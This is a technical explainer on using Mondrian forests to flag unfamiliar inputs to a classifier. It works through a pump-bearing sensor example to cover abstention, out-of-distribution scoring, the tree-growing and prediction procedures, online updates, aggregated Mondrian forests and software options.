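# Using Mondrian forests to flag unfamiliar inputs to a classifier

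## What the flag has to do, and the concepts it rests on

A Mondrian forest is a machine-learning model built from many random decision trees. Like other forests, it predicts a label by averaging its trees' predictions. Its trees also store the region their training data occupied, and the forest's prediction becomes less certain as an input moves away from that region. An engineer can use this loss of certainty as a flag, so that the system withholds its label or alerts a person when the loss is large enough.

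A water pump has two sensors on its main bearing, one for temperature and one for vibration. A maintenance team has collected 2,000 pairs of readings and labelled each pair "healthy" or "worn". Healthy bearings ran at 40 to 65 °C and vibrated at 1 to 4 mm/s. Worn ones ran at 55 to 90 °C and vibrated at 3 to 9 mm/s. A program trained on these pairs labels new readings well. Then the temperature sensor's cable breaks, and the next reading arrives as −50 °C and 2 mm/s. Nothing in the training data is close to this reading, but the program returns "healthy" with 100% confidence, and it will keep doing so even if the bearing overheats.

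The program is a classifier, a function that takes a list of measured numbers (the features) and returns one label from a fixed set (the classes). It learned to do this from labelled examples, and the training distribution is the process that produced them. Here, that process is this pump, with working sensors, under the loads of the months when the team took its readings. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other process. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to answer, lists broken sensors among the causes, along with gradual drift, situations missing from the training set, and inputs that somebody built to mislead the model. The old labels may still apply to an OOD input, as when a replacement thermometer reads five degrees high. But a pump with a sound bearing and a blocked inlet may give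 readings that belong to neither class, and then no label the classifier can return describes the fault.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A second reading, 61 °C and 3.8 mm/s, has plenty of training readings close by, but about half came from healthy bearings and half from worn ones. Because the classes overlap there, the classifier's best output is a probability near 50%, and more readings of the same kind would leave it there. The reading at −50 °C is a different problem, because nobody has labelled anything like it. Hendrickx and colleagues call refusing to classify the overlapping reading "ambiguity rejection" and refusing to classify the distant one "novelty rejection". They add that ambiguity can also come from the model itself, for instance when it uses a straight boundary between classes that a curve would separate.

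Abstention, the classifier's refusal to give a label, may be right in both cases, since the label has a fair chance of being wrong and a wrong label may be worse than using ten minutes of a technician's time. But the technician should respond to the overlapping reading with a further measurement, perhaps an oil sample, and to the distant one by replacing the cable. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical study of systems that abstain, also distinguishes the two reasons for abstaining in tumour diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know which of them applied.

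A score can easily confuse uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity of the input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that much of the field makes this mistake. Label uncertainty concerns which of the known classes fits best, but the operator wants to know whether the input came from the training distribution at all. In the paper's example, a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it confidently. Conversely, a score based on label uncertainty would flag an ordinary picture that is hard to label.

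Li and colleagues direct this objection at neural networks trained only on the known classes. A Mondrian forest is attractive because it scores how far an input lies from the training inputs, which avoids some of the objection but not all of it. A rare but genuine reading on the hottest day of the year lies at the edge of the data and may raise a flag, though nothing has changed. A thermometer stuck at 55 °C is broken, but its readings all land in the middle of the data, where no measure of distance can pick them out. "Unfamiliar" and "OOD" overlap a good deal, but a forest can detect only the unfamiliar.

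### Why ordinary trees are confident far from their data

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, says that uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge should be low inside the training set and high outside it. Ordinary decision trees have no mechanism for this.

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no cuts on single features. In the pump's case, the first might be "temperature at most 62 °C?" and the next "vibration at most 4.5 mm/s?". Each final region is a leaf, and the tree's prediction is the mix of labels among the training points in that leaf. *Mondrian Forests* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2014) formally defines a tree as starting from the whole of space, with every cut dividing a region completely into two. The difficulty is that the leaves therefore cover all of space, and the outermost ones have no outer edge. The leaf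 "at most 62 °C and at most 4.5 mm/s" contains several hundred healthy bearings, but it also covers temperatures of −50 °C and even −5,000 °C.

A random forest averages many such trees, each grown with some randomness in the data or the features it may use. The trees can still agree about a strange input, as they do on the broken thermometer's reading of −50 °C. One tree cuts at 61 °C and another at 63 °C, and the reading is below both.

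*Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (2022) shows the effect on five artificial problems that are small enough to plot, each with two features, two classes and 10,000 training points inside a square running from −1 to 1 on both axes. Forests of 500 trees made predictions in the surrounding band, out to 5 in each direction. The sensible confidence there is 0.5, since there are two classes and no data, but the forests' average confidence was close to 1. People did better in a companion experiment, in which 126 participants looked at similar clouds of points and judged how a new point should be labelled. Their answers settled around 0.5 far from the cloud.

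Not every ensemble of trees fails in this way. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) tested boosted trees, which are grown in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. OOD inputs tended to receive more uncertain labels, and the paper suggests this was because they fell into leaves with a mixture of classes. That is more luck than design, since the output depends on which leaf happens to extend in the input's direction and stays the same however far the input lies beyond the data. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a tree of this kind estimates how probable each label is given the input, but holds no information about how probable the input was. It can therefore support refusals for ambiguity but not for novelty.

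In a Mondrian tree, by contrast, each cut applies only inside the smallest box that encloses the training points at that node. The cut leaves the space outside the box undivided, so a distant input can branch off before it reaches a leaf. Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2016) write in *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* that, as a result, the prediction shrinks back towards the prior (what the model would assume with no data) as an input moves away. They also concede that the 2014 work tested only the forest's accuracy, not its uncertainty.

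Mondrian forests are built on an earlier random process, which Roy and Teh devised in *The Mondrian Process* to model relations between pairs of objects, such as which countries import from which. They named it after the painter Piet Mondrian because its nested, axis-aligned cuts resemble his abstract grids. "Mondrian conformal prediction" is an unrelated method that sorts examples into groups, often by class, and calibrates its error rate separately within each group.

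### Two ways to install the forest

In one design, the Mondrian forest itself classifies the pump's readings, and the system abstains when the forest's output is too uncertain. This leaves only one model to train and maintain, and the system can respond to ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones because the forest's output reflects both. However, the forest must also be good enough at the main task. Because it makes its cuts without using the labels, it is less accurate when many features are irrelevant.

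In the other design, the forest runs beside an existing classifier as a monitor. Both receive the reading. The classifier supplies the label, and the forest's output determines whether that label should be relied on. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the advantages of a filter that works independently of the classifier. An engineer can add it to a system already in service, it works with any kind of classifier, and it is clear which component caused a refusal. But it cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes, so it suits unfamiliar inputs and does little for ambiguous ones. A monitor can also make some use of the classifier's answer. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) describes a system that takes the label from an existing classifier, measures the input's distance to the nearest training example with that label, and abstains if the distance is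 extreme. That system contains no Mondrian forest, but it divides the work between classifier and monitor in the same way.

A good reason to monitor neural networks is that good calibration on ordinary inputs guarantees nothing about distant ones. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) trained six methods on artificial data with two features and two classes. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary inputs, meaning that when a method gave a class a probability of 80%, the class turned up about 80% of the time. Most of the data lay within about 30 units of its centre. On points 700 to 1,000 units away, the four methods based on neural networks, in their standard form, reported no higher uncertainty, while a Gaussian process, a slower statistical method, did. The study covers only a few small datasets, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

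### Measuring a flag

Either design scores each input and flags those whose score exceeds a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs flagged, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs flagged. If the system abstains on flagged inputs, coverage (the share of all inputs it still answers) and the error rate among those answers also matter.

Suppose a test set for the pump holds 1,000 ordinary readings and 50 readings from broken sensors. The classifier mislabels 30 of the ordinary readings, and any label it gives a reading from a broken sensor counts as an error. A high threshold flags 20 ordinary readings, 8 of them mislabelled, and 40 readings from broken sensors. A lower threshold flags 100 ordinary readings, 15 of them mislabelled, and 48 from broken sensors.

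| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Share answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer everything) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7.6% |
| High | 2% | 80% | 94.3% | 3.2% |
| Lower | 10% | 96% | 85.9% | 1.9% |

The lower threshold catches 8 more broken sensors than the high one but causes 80 more interruptions over ordinary readings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected fault does, so statistics alone can't settle the choice. The 8 mislabelled readings at the high threshold make the flag look worse by the false alarm rate but better by the error rate. If faults were rare, with only one reading in a thousand coming from a broken sensor, the high threshold would raise about 25 false alarms for every real one.

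To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and a random score has 0.5. Below 0.5, OOD inputs tend to score lower than ordinary ones. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* tested random forests on five problems. Their AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86 on three of them, so their confidence still ranked inputs usefully even though it was far too high. It was 0.55 on a spiral and 0.29 on a problem made of two rings, where points outside the data mostly looked safer than points inside it. Replacing the constant prediction in each leaf with one that fades with distance raised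 the AUROC to between 0.97 and 0.99 on all five.

A score with a high AUROC for OOD detection is not necessarily good at preventing errors. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) compared uncertainty scores from models trained on different tasks, using fetal ultrasound images. Scores from models trained to recognise the scanner were better at detecting images whose visual characteristics had shifted. But scores from models trained to recognise the anatomical plane were generally better when the task was to name the plane and abstain where the answer was likely to be wrong. The researchers had expected the same models to do better at both. Anyone who runs a forest as a monitor beside another classifier should therefore measure both how well it detects OOD inputs and how well it prevents errors.

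In practice, abstaining can also prevent few errors relative to the number of correct answers it withholds. *What's on My Network?* (2025) describes a system that identifies the makers of internet-connected devices and abstains when a device lies too far from the centre of its predicted group. The system answered 84.76% of the time, and its accuracy on those answers was 0.44 percentage points higher than on the full set. Wrong answers made up 2.86% of all samples. Together, these figures imply that about 94% of the refused devices would have been labelled correctly, although the paper takes the accuracy gain as a sign that distance reliably captures uncertain predictions.

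## Growing the partition from training data

A Mondrian process repeatedly cuts a box at random, always at right angles to one of the axes. Each cut leaves two smaller boxes, which the process then cuts independently, and it tends to cut larger boxes sooner. Over an unbounded space the process makes infinitely many cuts, but a classifier needs only the ones that separate its training points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2014) keep just those cuts and call the result a Mondrian tree. The program draws each tree in the forest independently.

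### The procedure

The root node of the tree holds all the training points, and its clock starts at zero. At each node, the program does the following:

1. Find the smallest and largest value of each feature among the node's points. These limits define the data box. The sum of the box's side lengths is its linear dimension, L.
2. Draw a waiting time from an exponential distribution with rate L. The average wait is 1/L. In practice, the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(u)/L.
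3. Add the waiting time to the parent's split time (zero for the root). The sum is this node's split time. If it exceeds the lifetime, a limit the user sets in advance, the node stays uncut and becomes a leaf.
4. Otherwise, choose a feature with probability proportional to the box's side length in that feature.
5. Choose a cut point uniformly along that side.
6. Send the points at or below the cut to the left child and the rest to the right child, then repeat from step 1 for each child.

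A node has L = 0 if it contains only one point or if all its points coincide. Its wait is then infinite, so it becomes a leaf. For example, if the thermometer rounds to whole degrees, two identical readings may have different labels, and no cut can separate them.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also leave a node uncut when all its training points have the same label, which they call pausing. The example below uses pausing and an infinite lifetime. It takes five of the pump's readings and rescales each feature's full training range (40 to 90 °C and 1 to 9 mm/s) to run from 0 to 1.

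| Reading | Temperature | Vibration | Scaled values | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 °C | 1.8 mm/s | 0.10, 0.10 | healthy |
| B | 55 °C | 2.6 mm/s | 0.30, 0.20 | healthy |
| C | 60 °C | 4.2 mm/s | 0.40, 0.40 | worn |
| D | 75 °C | 5.8 mm/s | 0.70, 0.60 | worn |
| E | 85 °C | 7.4 mm/s | 0.90, 0.80 | worn |

The root's data box runs from 0.10 to 0.90 in temperature and from 0.10 to 0.80 in vibration, so L = 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. If the program draws u = 0.55, the wait is −ln(0.55)/1.5, or about 0.40. The program then picks temperature, which had a probability of 0.8/1.5 (53%), and a cut point of 0.50, which is 65 °C. Readings A, B and C go left, and D and E go right.

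D and E are both worn, so their node pauses. A, B and C have mixed labels. Their box measures 0.3 by 0.3, which gives L = 0.6 and an average wait of 1.67. If the wait drawn is 1.20, the split time is 0.40 + 1.20 = 1.60. The features are equally likely to be chosen this time, and the program picks vibration and a cut at 0.30, or 3.4 mm/s. A and B go to one leaf, and C goes to another.

| Node | Temperature limits | Vibration limits | L | Split time | Cut |
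|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (root) | 0.10–0.90 | 0.10–0.80 | 1.5 | 0.40 | temperature at 0.50 |
| A, B, C | 0.10–0.40 | 0.10–0.40 | 0.6 | 1.60 | vibration at 0.30 |
| D, E | 0.70–0.90 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.4 | none | paused, worn |
| A, B | 0.10–0.30 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.3 | none | paused, healthy |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | none | leaf, worn |

### How the tree differs from an ordinary one

A cut in a Mondrian tree applies only inside the box that bounds its node's data. The cut at 3.4 mm/s therefore covers only 45 to 60 °C, whereas an ordinary tree would extend it to everything at or below 65 °C. This is why a Mondrian tree has to store each node's limits as well as its cut.

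The labels also don't affect where a cut is placed, although with pausing they determine where cutting stops. An ordinary tree tries many cuts and keeps the one that separates the labels best. On these five readings it would cut temperature between B and C, at perhaps 57 °C, and need no further cuts. The Mondrian tree's first cut was less useful, so it needed a second.

Averaging over many trees makes up for much of the accuracy lost by cutting without labels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared forests of 100 trees on handwritten digits, satellite images and letters, and the Mondrian forest came very close to the accuracy of ordinary random forests trained on the same data. It did worse on DNA sequences, where many of the features were irrelevant. For a monitor, cutting without labels has an advantage, because it can pick up faults in features that don't help predict the label. Suppose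 the pump had a third sensor, for room humidity, which is unrelated to bearing wear. A tree that chose cuts by label would seldom use humidity, so a fault in that sensor would hardly affect the tree's output.

### Self-consistency

Suppose one engineer grows a tree on all five readings, then removes D and E and any cut that no longer separates any readings. Another grows a tree on A, B and C only. Their trees will usually differ because both are random, but both methods produce any given tree with the same probability. Roy and Teh designed the Mondrian process to have this property, called self-consistency.

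*The Mondrian Process in Machine Learning* (Balog, 2015) explains it with competing alarm clocks. The box around all five readings has L = 1.5, and the box around A, B and C has L = 0.6. A random cut of the larger box therefore passes through the smaller box along 0.6 units of length and misses it along the other 0.9. An "inside" clock rings at rate 0.6 and an "outside" clock at rate 0.9. The time until the first ring is exponential with rate 1.5, and the inside clock rings first with probability 0.6/1.5, or 40%. Together the two clocks are equivalent to the single draw in the procedure.

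In the example, the outside clock rang first. The cut at 65 °C missed the smaller box, so A, B and C stayed together and the inside clock kept running. Exponential waits are memoryless, so however long a clock has run, its remaining wait has the same distribution as at the start. The cut at 65 °C therefore did not affect when the smaller box was first cut, which was at time 1.60 in this draw. Over many draws, this time follows an exponential distribution with rate 0.6, as it would if D and E were not in the data. After a cut passes through the smaller box, the two halves continue independently and the same argument applies to each.

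Self-consistency also lets step 1 shrink every box to fit its data. A cut in the empty margin around a node's points separates none of them, and skipping it doesn't change the distribution of the cuts that do separate points.

### Adding a training point

To add a point, the program treats the existing tree as a larger tree with that point removed, and samples only the missing part. Starting at the root, it sums how far the point lies beyond the data box in each feature. This sum is the distance outside the box, η, which equals the amount L would grow if the box were extended to include the point.

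The program then draws a waiting time with rate η and adds it to the parent's split time. If the sum is earlier than the node's own split time, the program adds a new cut above the node. Otherwise it expands the box to include the point, extends the existing cut across the larger box, and moves the point down to the child on its side of the cut. A point already inside the box has η = 0, so it moves down without a new cut.

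A badly overheating bearing reads 110 °C and 9 mm/s, and the team has labelled it worn. Its scaled values are 1.40 and 1.00, so it lies 0.50 beyond the root's box in temperature and 0.20 beyond it in vibration, and η = 0.70. If the program draws a wait of 0.25, the new cut comes before the root's split time of 0.40. The cut is on temperature with probability 5/7, in which case it falls between 0.90 and 1.40, say at 1.10 (95 °C). The new reading then gets its own leaf on one side, and the old tree stays unchanged on the other. If the wait is 1.90 instead, the root's cut at 65 °C extends across the larger box. The reading moves down to the node that holds D and E, which is also worn, and stays there.

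A reading from a healthy bearing at 62.5 °C and 3.8 mm/s changes the original five-reading tree differently. Its scaled values, 0.45 and 0.35, lie inside the root's box, so it goes left. There it lies only 0.05 outside the box around A, B and C. The average wait for a new cut is 20, so the program will almost certainly extend the existing cut. The reading then reaches C's leaf. Because its label differs from C's, the program ends the pause and applies the ordinary procedure to the two readings, which splits the leaf.

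Lakshminarayanan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, earlier online decision trees could only split leaves. In such trees, a poor cut made near the root when little data has arrived stays above every later cut. A Mondrian tree can gain a new cut at any level, and the updated tree has exactly the same distribution as a tree grown from scratch on all the data, regardless of the order in which the points arrived. This remains true when the program pauses at a node, because it has drawn nothing below that node that a new point could contradict. The program must keep the paused node's training points in memory in case it needs to split them later. A forest that trains on faulty readings will stop flagging them, so whether a deployed system should add live readings to its forest is a separate decision.

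Published estimates of the time an update takes differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give order log n for adding the nth point if the tree stays balanced, because the program follows a single path from root to leaf. Adding a whole dataset one point at a time then takes order n log n, compared with n² log n for retraining an ordinary forest after every point. Their trees were only somewhat deeper than perfectly balanced ones, with an average depth of 23.2 on 15,000 letters, where log₂ n is 13.9. Mourtada, Gaïffas and Scornet (2019) prove in *AMF* that the expected depth grows as log n if the data's density doesn't vary too sharply along any one feature, yet they list the original forest's update time as order n.

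The difference may come from how the forest smooths its labels. Each node's prediction draws on its parent's, so a change near the root can affect every prediction below it. A program that stores those predictions and refreshes them all does order n work, while one that stores only label counts and computes predictions on request follows one path through the tree. In both cases the work also grows in proportion to the number of features, because every node on the path has a lower and an upper limit for each feature.

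### Settings

The lifetime controls how fine the partition becomes. In the worked example, a lifetime of 1.0 would have kept the cut at 65 °C and dropped the one at 3.4 mm/s. A finite lifetime can prevent overfitting. Balog used forests of 200 trees to estimate the density of measurements from one species of iris. As the lifetime increased, the fit to the training data kept improving, but the fit to held-out data peaked and then fell. Trying several lifetimes takes little computation, because a tree grown to a long lifetime contains all the cuts it had at shorter ones, so one set of trees is enough to compare them.

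But a sensible lifetime for one problem is a poor guide to the right lifetime for another. Mourtada and colleagues use the result that a process running for time λ on a d-dimensional box with sides of length 1 produces (1 + λ)^d cells on average. With λ = 10, that is 121 cells for two features and about 26 billion for ten. A tree grown on finite data can't have more leaves than data points, but the formula shows how quickly the effect of a given lifetime changes with the number of features. In their 2016 paper on regression, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain that they had set the lifetime to infinity because it is hard to specify, and had used another rule to stop the cutting. An infinite lifetime is a reasonable starting point for the pump as well.

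The usual stopping rule for a classifier is pausing. It keeps the tree small because the program does not cut large regions where every bearing was healthy. It also leaves larger boxes at the leaves, which affects how readily an input counts as outside the data. An engineer who cares more about flagging unfamiliar inputs than about saving memory may want to try the forest without pausing.

A minimum number of samples per split is useful where the classes overlap. Around 61 °C and 3.8 mm/s, about half of the bearings were worn. With pausing alone, the program would keep cutting there until it had isolated small groups with matching labels, often single readings. With a minimum of 10, the last few readings stay together in a leaf that records a mixture of labels. The 2016 regression forests also used a minimum of 10. They needed the rule because numerical targets seldom match exactly, so pausing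 would almost never apply.

The number of trees is the easiest setting to choose. Adding trees doesn't cause overfitting, because the forest's average settles towards a fixed value. The random error in that average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trees. If a probability varies from tree to tree with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average has a standard error of about 0.06 with 10 trees and 0.02 with 100. An alarm threshold needs stable scores, so 100 is a better choice than the 10 that some packages use by default. Computation grows in proportion to the number of trees, though the trees can run in parallel.

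Feature scaling matters much more than it does for an ordinary tree, because L adds up lengths in different units. In raw units the pump's temperature spans 50 and its vibration 8, so 86% of first cuts would fall on temperature. With temperatures in Fahrenheit, the share would be 92%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues subtract each feature's minimum and divide by its range, as in the example above. This method is sensitive to outliers, so one stray training value of 540 °C would squeeze all the normal temperatures into a tenth of the scale, and temperature would get few useful cuts. Scaling by a range that covers the middle 98% of the data avoids this. Balog notes that the process stays self-consistent under any continuous measure of length, which would allow scaling by rank. However, ranks are unsuitable for a flag because every temperature above the training maximum would get the same rank.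 With any method, the scaling constants have to stay fixed once the tree exists, or its stored limits will no longer match newly scaled inputs.

The procedure requires features whose values have an order and a distance, so categorical features need to be converted first. Numbering the pump's manufacturer from 1 to 6 would impose an order that doesn't exist. The common alternative is to give each manufacturer its own column of zeros and ones. Mourtada and colleagues appear to have done this, since they list a car-evaluation dataset with 21 features, and its six categorical attributes have a total of 21 possible values.

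However, each of these columns has a side length of 1, so six manufacturers would contribute 6 to L and the two sensors only 2, and three quarters of the first cuts would fall on the manufacturer columns. Dividing those columns by 6 gives the manufacturer the same total weight as one sensor. A pump from a seventh manufacturer would have zeros in all six columns and lie inside the root's box, so a check for unknown categories should run before the forest. If there are few categories and plenty of data for each, training a separate forest for each category is simpler.

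### Aggregated Mondrian forests

Mourtada and colleagues devised a variant, the aggregated Mondrian forest (AMF), that makes more use of the labels. It places cuts at random in the same way but changes how each tree predicts. A pruning is either the full tree or a smaller version in which some internal nodes act as leaves. The worked example has three prunings: the full tree, the tree with only the cut at 65 °C, and the root alone. AMF takes a weighted average of the predictions from all prunings, giving more weight to those whose predictions, made before each past label arrived, were more accurate.

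The number of prunings grows exponentially with the size of the tree, but the program can compute the average exactly by storing two weights at each node. The first, w, falls as the node's own predictions accumulate losses. The second, w̄, combines the node with everything below it: w̄ = ½w + ½(w̄ of the left child × w̄ of the right child). At a leaf, w̄ equals w. Suppose a node has w = 0.02 and its children's w̄ values multiply to 0.06. Then w̄ = 0.04, and the final prediction gives a weight of one quarter to the node's own prediction and three quarters to the prediction from the branch below.

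Mourtada and colleagues prove that the total loss stays within 0.69 per node of the loss of any chosen pruning, however long the stream of data. Here the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The proof covers a version that makes cuts over the whole space. They could not extend it to the practical version used in their experiments, which cuts only within the data boxes, as the original forest does. On ten public datasets, the practical version almost always had the lowest average loss among the online methods they tried. Ordinary random forests, which pass over the data many times, generally did best on the four datasets where the comparison included them.

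None of this tested inputs from outside the training distribution. The published AMF algorithm lets a distant input branch off the tree, but it samples one random way of inserting the input, whereas the original Mondrian forest averages over all possible ways. Querying the same input twice can therefore return different probabilities.

### Software

The choice of package also determines the label model. The original forest smooths each node's label distribution towards its parent's. The documentation for onelearn, the Python package that accompanies the AMF work, describes a simpler model in which *AMFClassifier* adds a small constant to each class count and then averages over prunings. With two classes the constant is 0.5, so a leaf containing only reading C would give "worn" a probability of 1.5/2, or 75%. By default, the package grows 10 trees and does not split nodes while they contain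 only one class, although splitting them is sometimes better, according to the documentation.

There are few good implementations of the original label model. Mourtada and colleagues ran their 2019 comparisons with the Mondrian classifier in scikit-garden, an older Python library, and the 2014 paper came with its own research scripts. A team that wants a dependable version today may do best to write its own, since the growing procedure is short.

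River, a Python package for learning from data streams, is the most active of the maintained libraries. The release list on piwheels' *river* page shows version 0.26.1 on 21 August 2026. Earlier releases included an AMF classifier with the same label model as onelearn's, but the project's front page mentions only "decision trees and random forests", so it is worth checking that the current version still has it. irithyll, a Rust library that also had a release in 2026, contains a simplified Mondrian forest, but only for regression.

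Before using a package to flag unfamiliar inputs, an engineer should check that its prediction step lets inputs branch off. The onelearn documentation describes prediction along the path to the leaf that contains the input and doesn't mention branching off. A quick test is to compute the class probabilities at the coldest training temperature, at −50 °C and at −5,000 °C, with vibration held constant. If all three results are identical, the package extends the outermost leaves without limit, as an ordinary forest does.

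## Computing the uncertainty of a new input

To predict a label, the program works down the tree from the root, much as it does when adding a training point. At each node, it calculates how likely it is that a new cut would separate the input from the node's data, but it draws nothing at random and leaves the tree unchanged. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2014) point out that any single random insertion might give an overconfident prediction, so their algorithm averages over every possible insertion. It computes this average with an exact formula in one pass from root to leaf.

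### One pass down the tree

The program needs two numbers at each node. One is η, the distance outside the data box. The other is Δ, the node's split time minus its parent's (or minus zero at the root), which is how long the node existed before the process cut it. New cuts would arrive in the margin between the box and the input at rate η, and any of them would separate the input from the node's data. The chance that at least one arrives during Δ is the separation probability, s:

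s = 1 − exp(−Δη)

Balog states the same result as a theorem, though the printed exponent lacks its minus sign.

The program starts at the root with a remaining probability, r, of 1. At each node, it does the following:

1. Compute η, Δ and s.
2. Give the branch just above this node a weight of r × s. Multiply the branch's label distribution by this weight and add the result to the tree's prediction.
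3. If the node is a leaf, multiply the leaf's own label distribution by r × (1 − s), add that too, and stop.
4. Otherwise, multiply r by 1 − s, follow the cut to the child on the input's side, and repeat from step 1.

The broken thermometer's reading, −50 °C and 2 mm/s, has scaled values of −1.80 and 0.125. In the five-reading tree, the root's box starts at 0.10 in temperature, so η = 1.90. The root's split time is 0.40, so s = 1 − exp(−0.76), or 0.53. The remaining weight of 0.47 moves down to the node that holds A, B and C. Its box also starts at 0.10 and its Δ is 1.20, so s = 0.90 and the branch gets a weight of 0.47 × 0.90 = 0.42. The last 0.05 reaches the paused leaf that holds A and B.

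When the lifetime is infinite, the program sets every leaf's split time to infinity. An input outside the leaf's box then has s = 1, so all the remaining probability goes to separating there. An input inside the box has η = 0 and doesn't separate at all. The code should check for η = 0 first, because standard floating-point arithmetic evaluates infinity times zero as "not a number".

An engineer who wants the weights as well as the label can use scikit-garden's *weighted_decision_path* method, which returns the weight of every node on an input's path (*API documentation of skgarden*).

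### The label distribution at each node

Each node has its own label distribution, with a prior that favors distributions similar to its parent's. The node's distribution stays close to the parent's if the process cut the node soon after the parent, and depends more on the node's own labels the longer the time between the two cuts.

The 2014 paper expresses this assumption with a normalized stable process, a random distribution over labels whose average is the parent's distribution. Its one parameter is the discount, d = exp(−γΔ), where γ is a user-set constant. If a label has probability p at the parent, its probability at the child has variance (1 − d) × p(1 − p). The child therefore hardly differs from its parent when d is near 1, but as d approaches 0, the variance nears its largest possible value, and under the model nearly all the child's labels are likely to be the same. The root has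 no parent, so a uniform distribution over the classes takes the place of the parent's distribution.

Discounts multiply along a path, and their product depends only on the total time between two nodes. Inserting a branch between them therefore doesn't change how closely they should agree under the model.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set γ to 10 times the number of features. With this setting, the root's discount averages 1/11 if every feature fills its scaled range, and discounts tend to be even smaller deeper in the tree. Nodes therefore inherit little from their parents. A lower γ would smooth the labels more.

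Calculating the exact distributions given the training labels is intractable. The program uses an approximation from language modelling, interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing, in which a parent counts how many of its children contain a label and ignores how many readings have it. At a leaf, c(k) is the number of training points with label k. The capped count, t(k), is 1 if the label occurs at the node and 0 if it doesn't. At an internal node, c(k) is the sum of the two children's capped counts, so it can only be 0, 1 or 2. With C and T as the totals of c(k) and t(k) over all labels, the node's distribution is:

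G(k) = [c(k) − d × t(k)] / C + (d × T / C) × G_parent(k)

The discount removes a little from the count of every label present and redistributes it according to the parent's distribution.

In the five-reading tree, the root's left child contains both labels and its right child contains only "worn". The root's counts are therefore 1 for healthy and 2 for worn, which gives a distribution of 33% healthy and 67% worn, although two of the five readings (40%) are healthy. In a larger dataset, both children of the root would normally contain both labels, so the counts would be 2 and 2 and the distribution would be 50–50, even if 1,950 of the 2,000 bearings were healthy.

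With an infinite lifetime, Δ is infinite and d is zero at a leaf, so the leaf's distribution is the mix of labels among its training points. A paused leaf has only one label, so it gives that label a probability of 100%. For an input inside such a leaf's box, the forest's prediction can fall below 100% only if other trees give different predictions or the input could separate in them.

### The label distribution at a branch

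A branch that contains only the new input has no labels of its own, so it takes the distribution of the new node above it. That distribution combines two things, equal shares for all the classes present at the existing node and the parent's distribution:

G_branch(k) = (1 − d̄) × t(k)/T + d̄ × G_parent(k)

Here d̄ is the average discount over all the times at which the separating cut could have happened. It has an exact formula:

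d̄ = [η / (η + γ)] × [1 − exp(−(η + γ)Δ)] / [1 − exp(−ηΔ)]

A distant input tends to separate soon after the parent's cut, which makes d̄ larger, so it inherits more from the parent.

When an input separates above the root, the parent's distribution is uniform. The equal shares are also uniform as long as every class occurs in the training data, so d̄ has no effect, and the input gets exactly 1/K for each of K classes, or 50% for each of the pump's two. This is the greatest possible uncertainty about the label, which is appropriate for flagging unfamiliar inputs. It would be a poor forecast if most bearings were healthy, because it ignores how common each class is.

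The table gives the complete calculation for five temperatures, with vibration fixed at 2 mm/s and γ = 20. It covers only the five-reading tree, so the percentages illustrate the method and don't predict what a full forest would give.

| Temperature | η | Weight above the root | Weight above A, B, C | Weight above A, B | Probability of "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
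| 35 °C | 0.20 | 7.7% | 19.7% | 72.6% | 86% |
| 0 °C | 0.90 | 30.2% | 46.1% | 23.7% | 61% |
| −50 °C | 1.90 | 53.2% | 42.0% | 4.8% | 52% |
| −5,000 °C | 100.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

An ordinary tree with the same cuts would return 100% in every row.

Separation lowers confidence only when the node where it happens contains more than one class. At 35 °C, nearly three quarters of the weight lies on the branch above A and B. Both readings are healthy, so that branch gives "healthy" a probability of 99.5%. The other two branches cause almost all of the fall to 86%.

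### The regression version

To predict the bearing's remaining hours of life, the team would need a forest for numerical targets. The separation probabilities and weights stay the same, but each node has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in place of label probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016) assume that a node's mean equals its parent's plus a random difference. The variance of that difference is γ₁ × [σ(γ₂τ) − σ(γ₂τ_parent)], where τ and τ_parent are the split times of the node and its parent, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Because the sigmoid levels off, nodes deep in the tree tend to have means closer to their parents' means.

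A tree's prediction is a weighted mixture of Gaussians, one for each place where the input could end up. If these have weights w, means m and variances v, the mixture has mean Σwm and variance Σw(v + m²) − (Σwm)². The mixture's variance therefore rises if the individual variances are larger or if the means are further apart.

The 2016 paper also explains why the nodes need a hierarchy. If the leaves had independent distributions, an input that branched off anywhere would get the overall prior, which would bias the predictions in most applications. With a hierarchy, an input just outside a small box gets a prediction based on the nodes around it.

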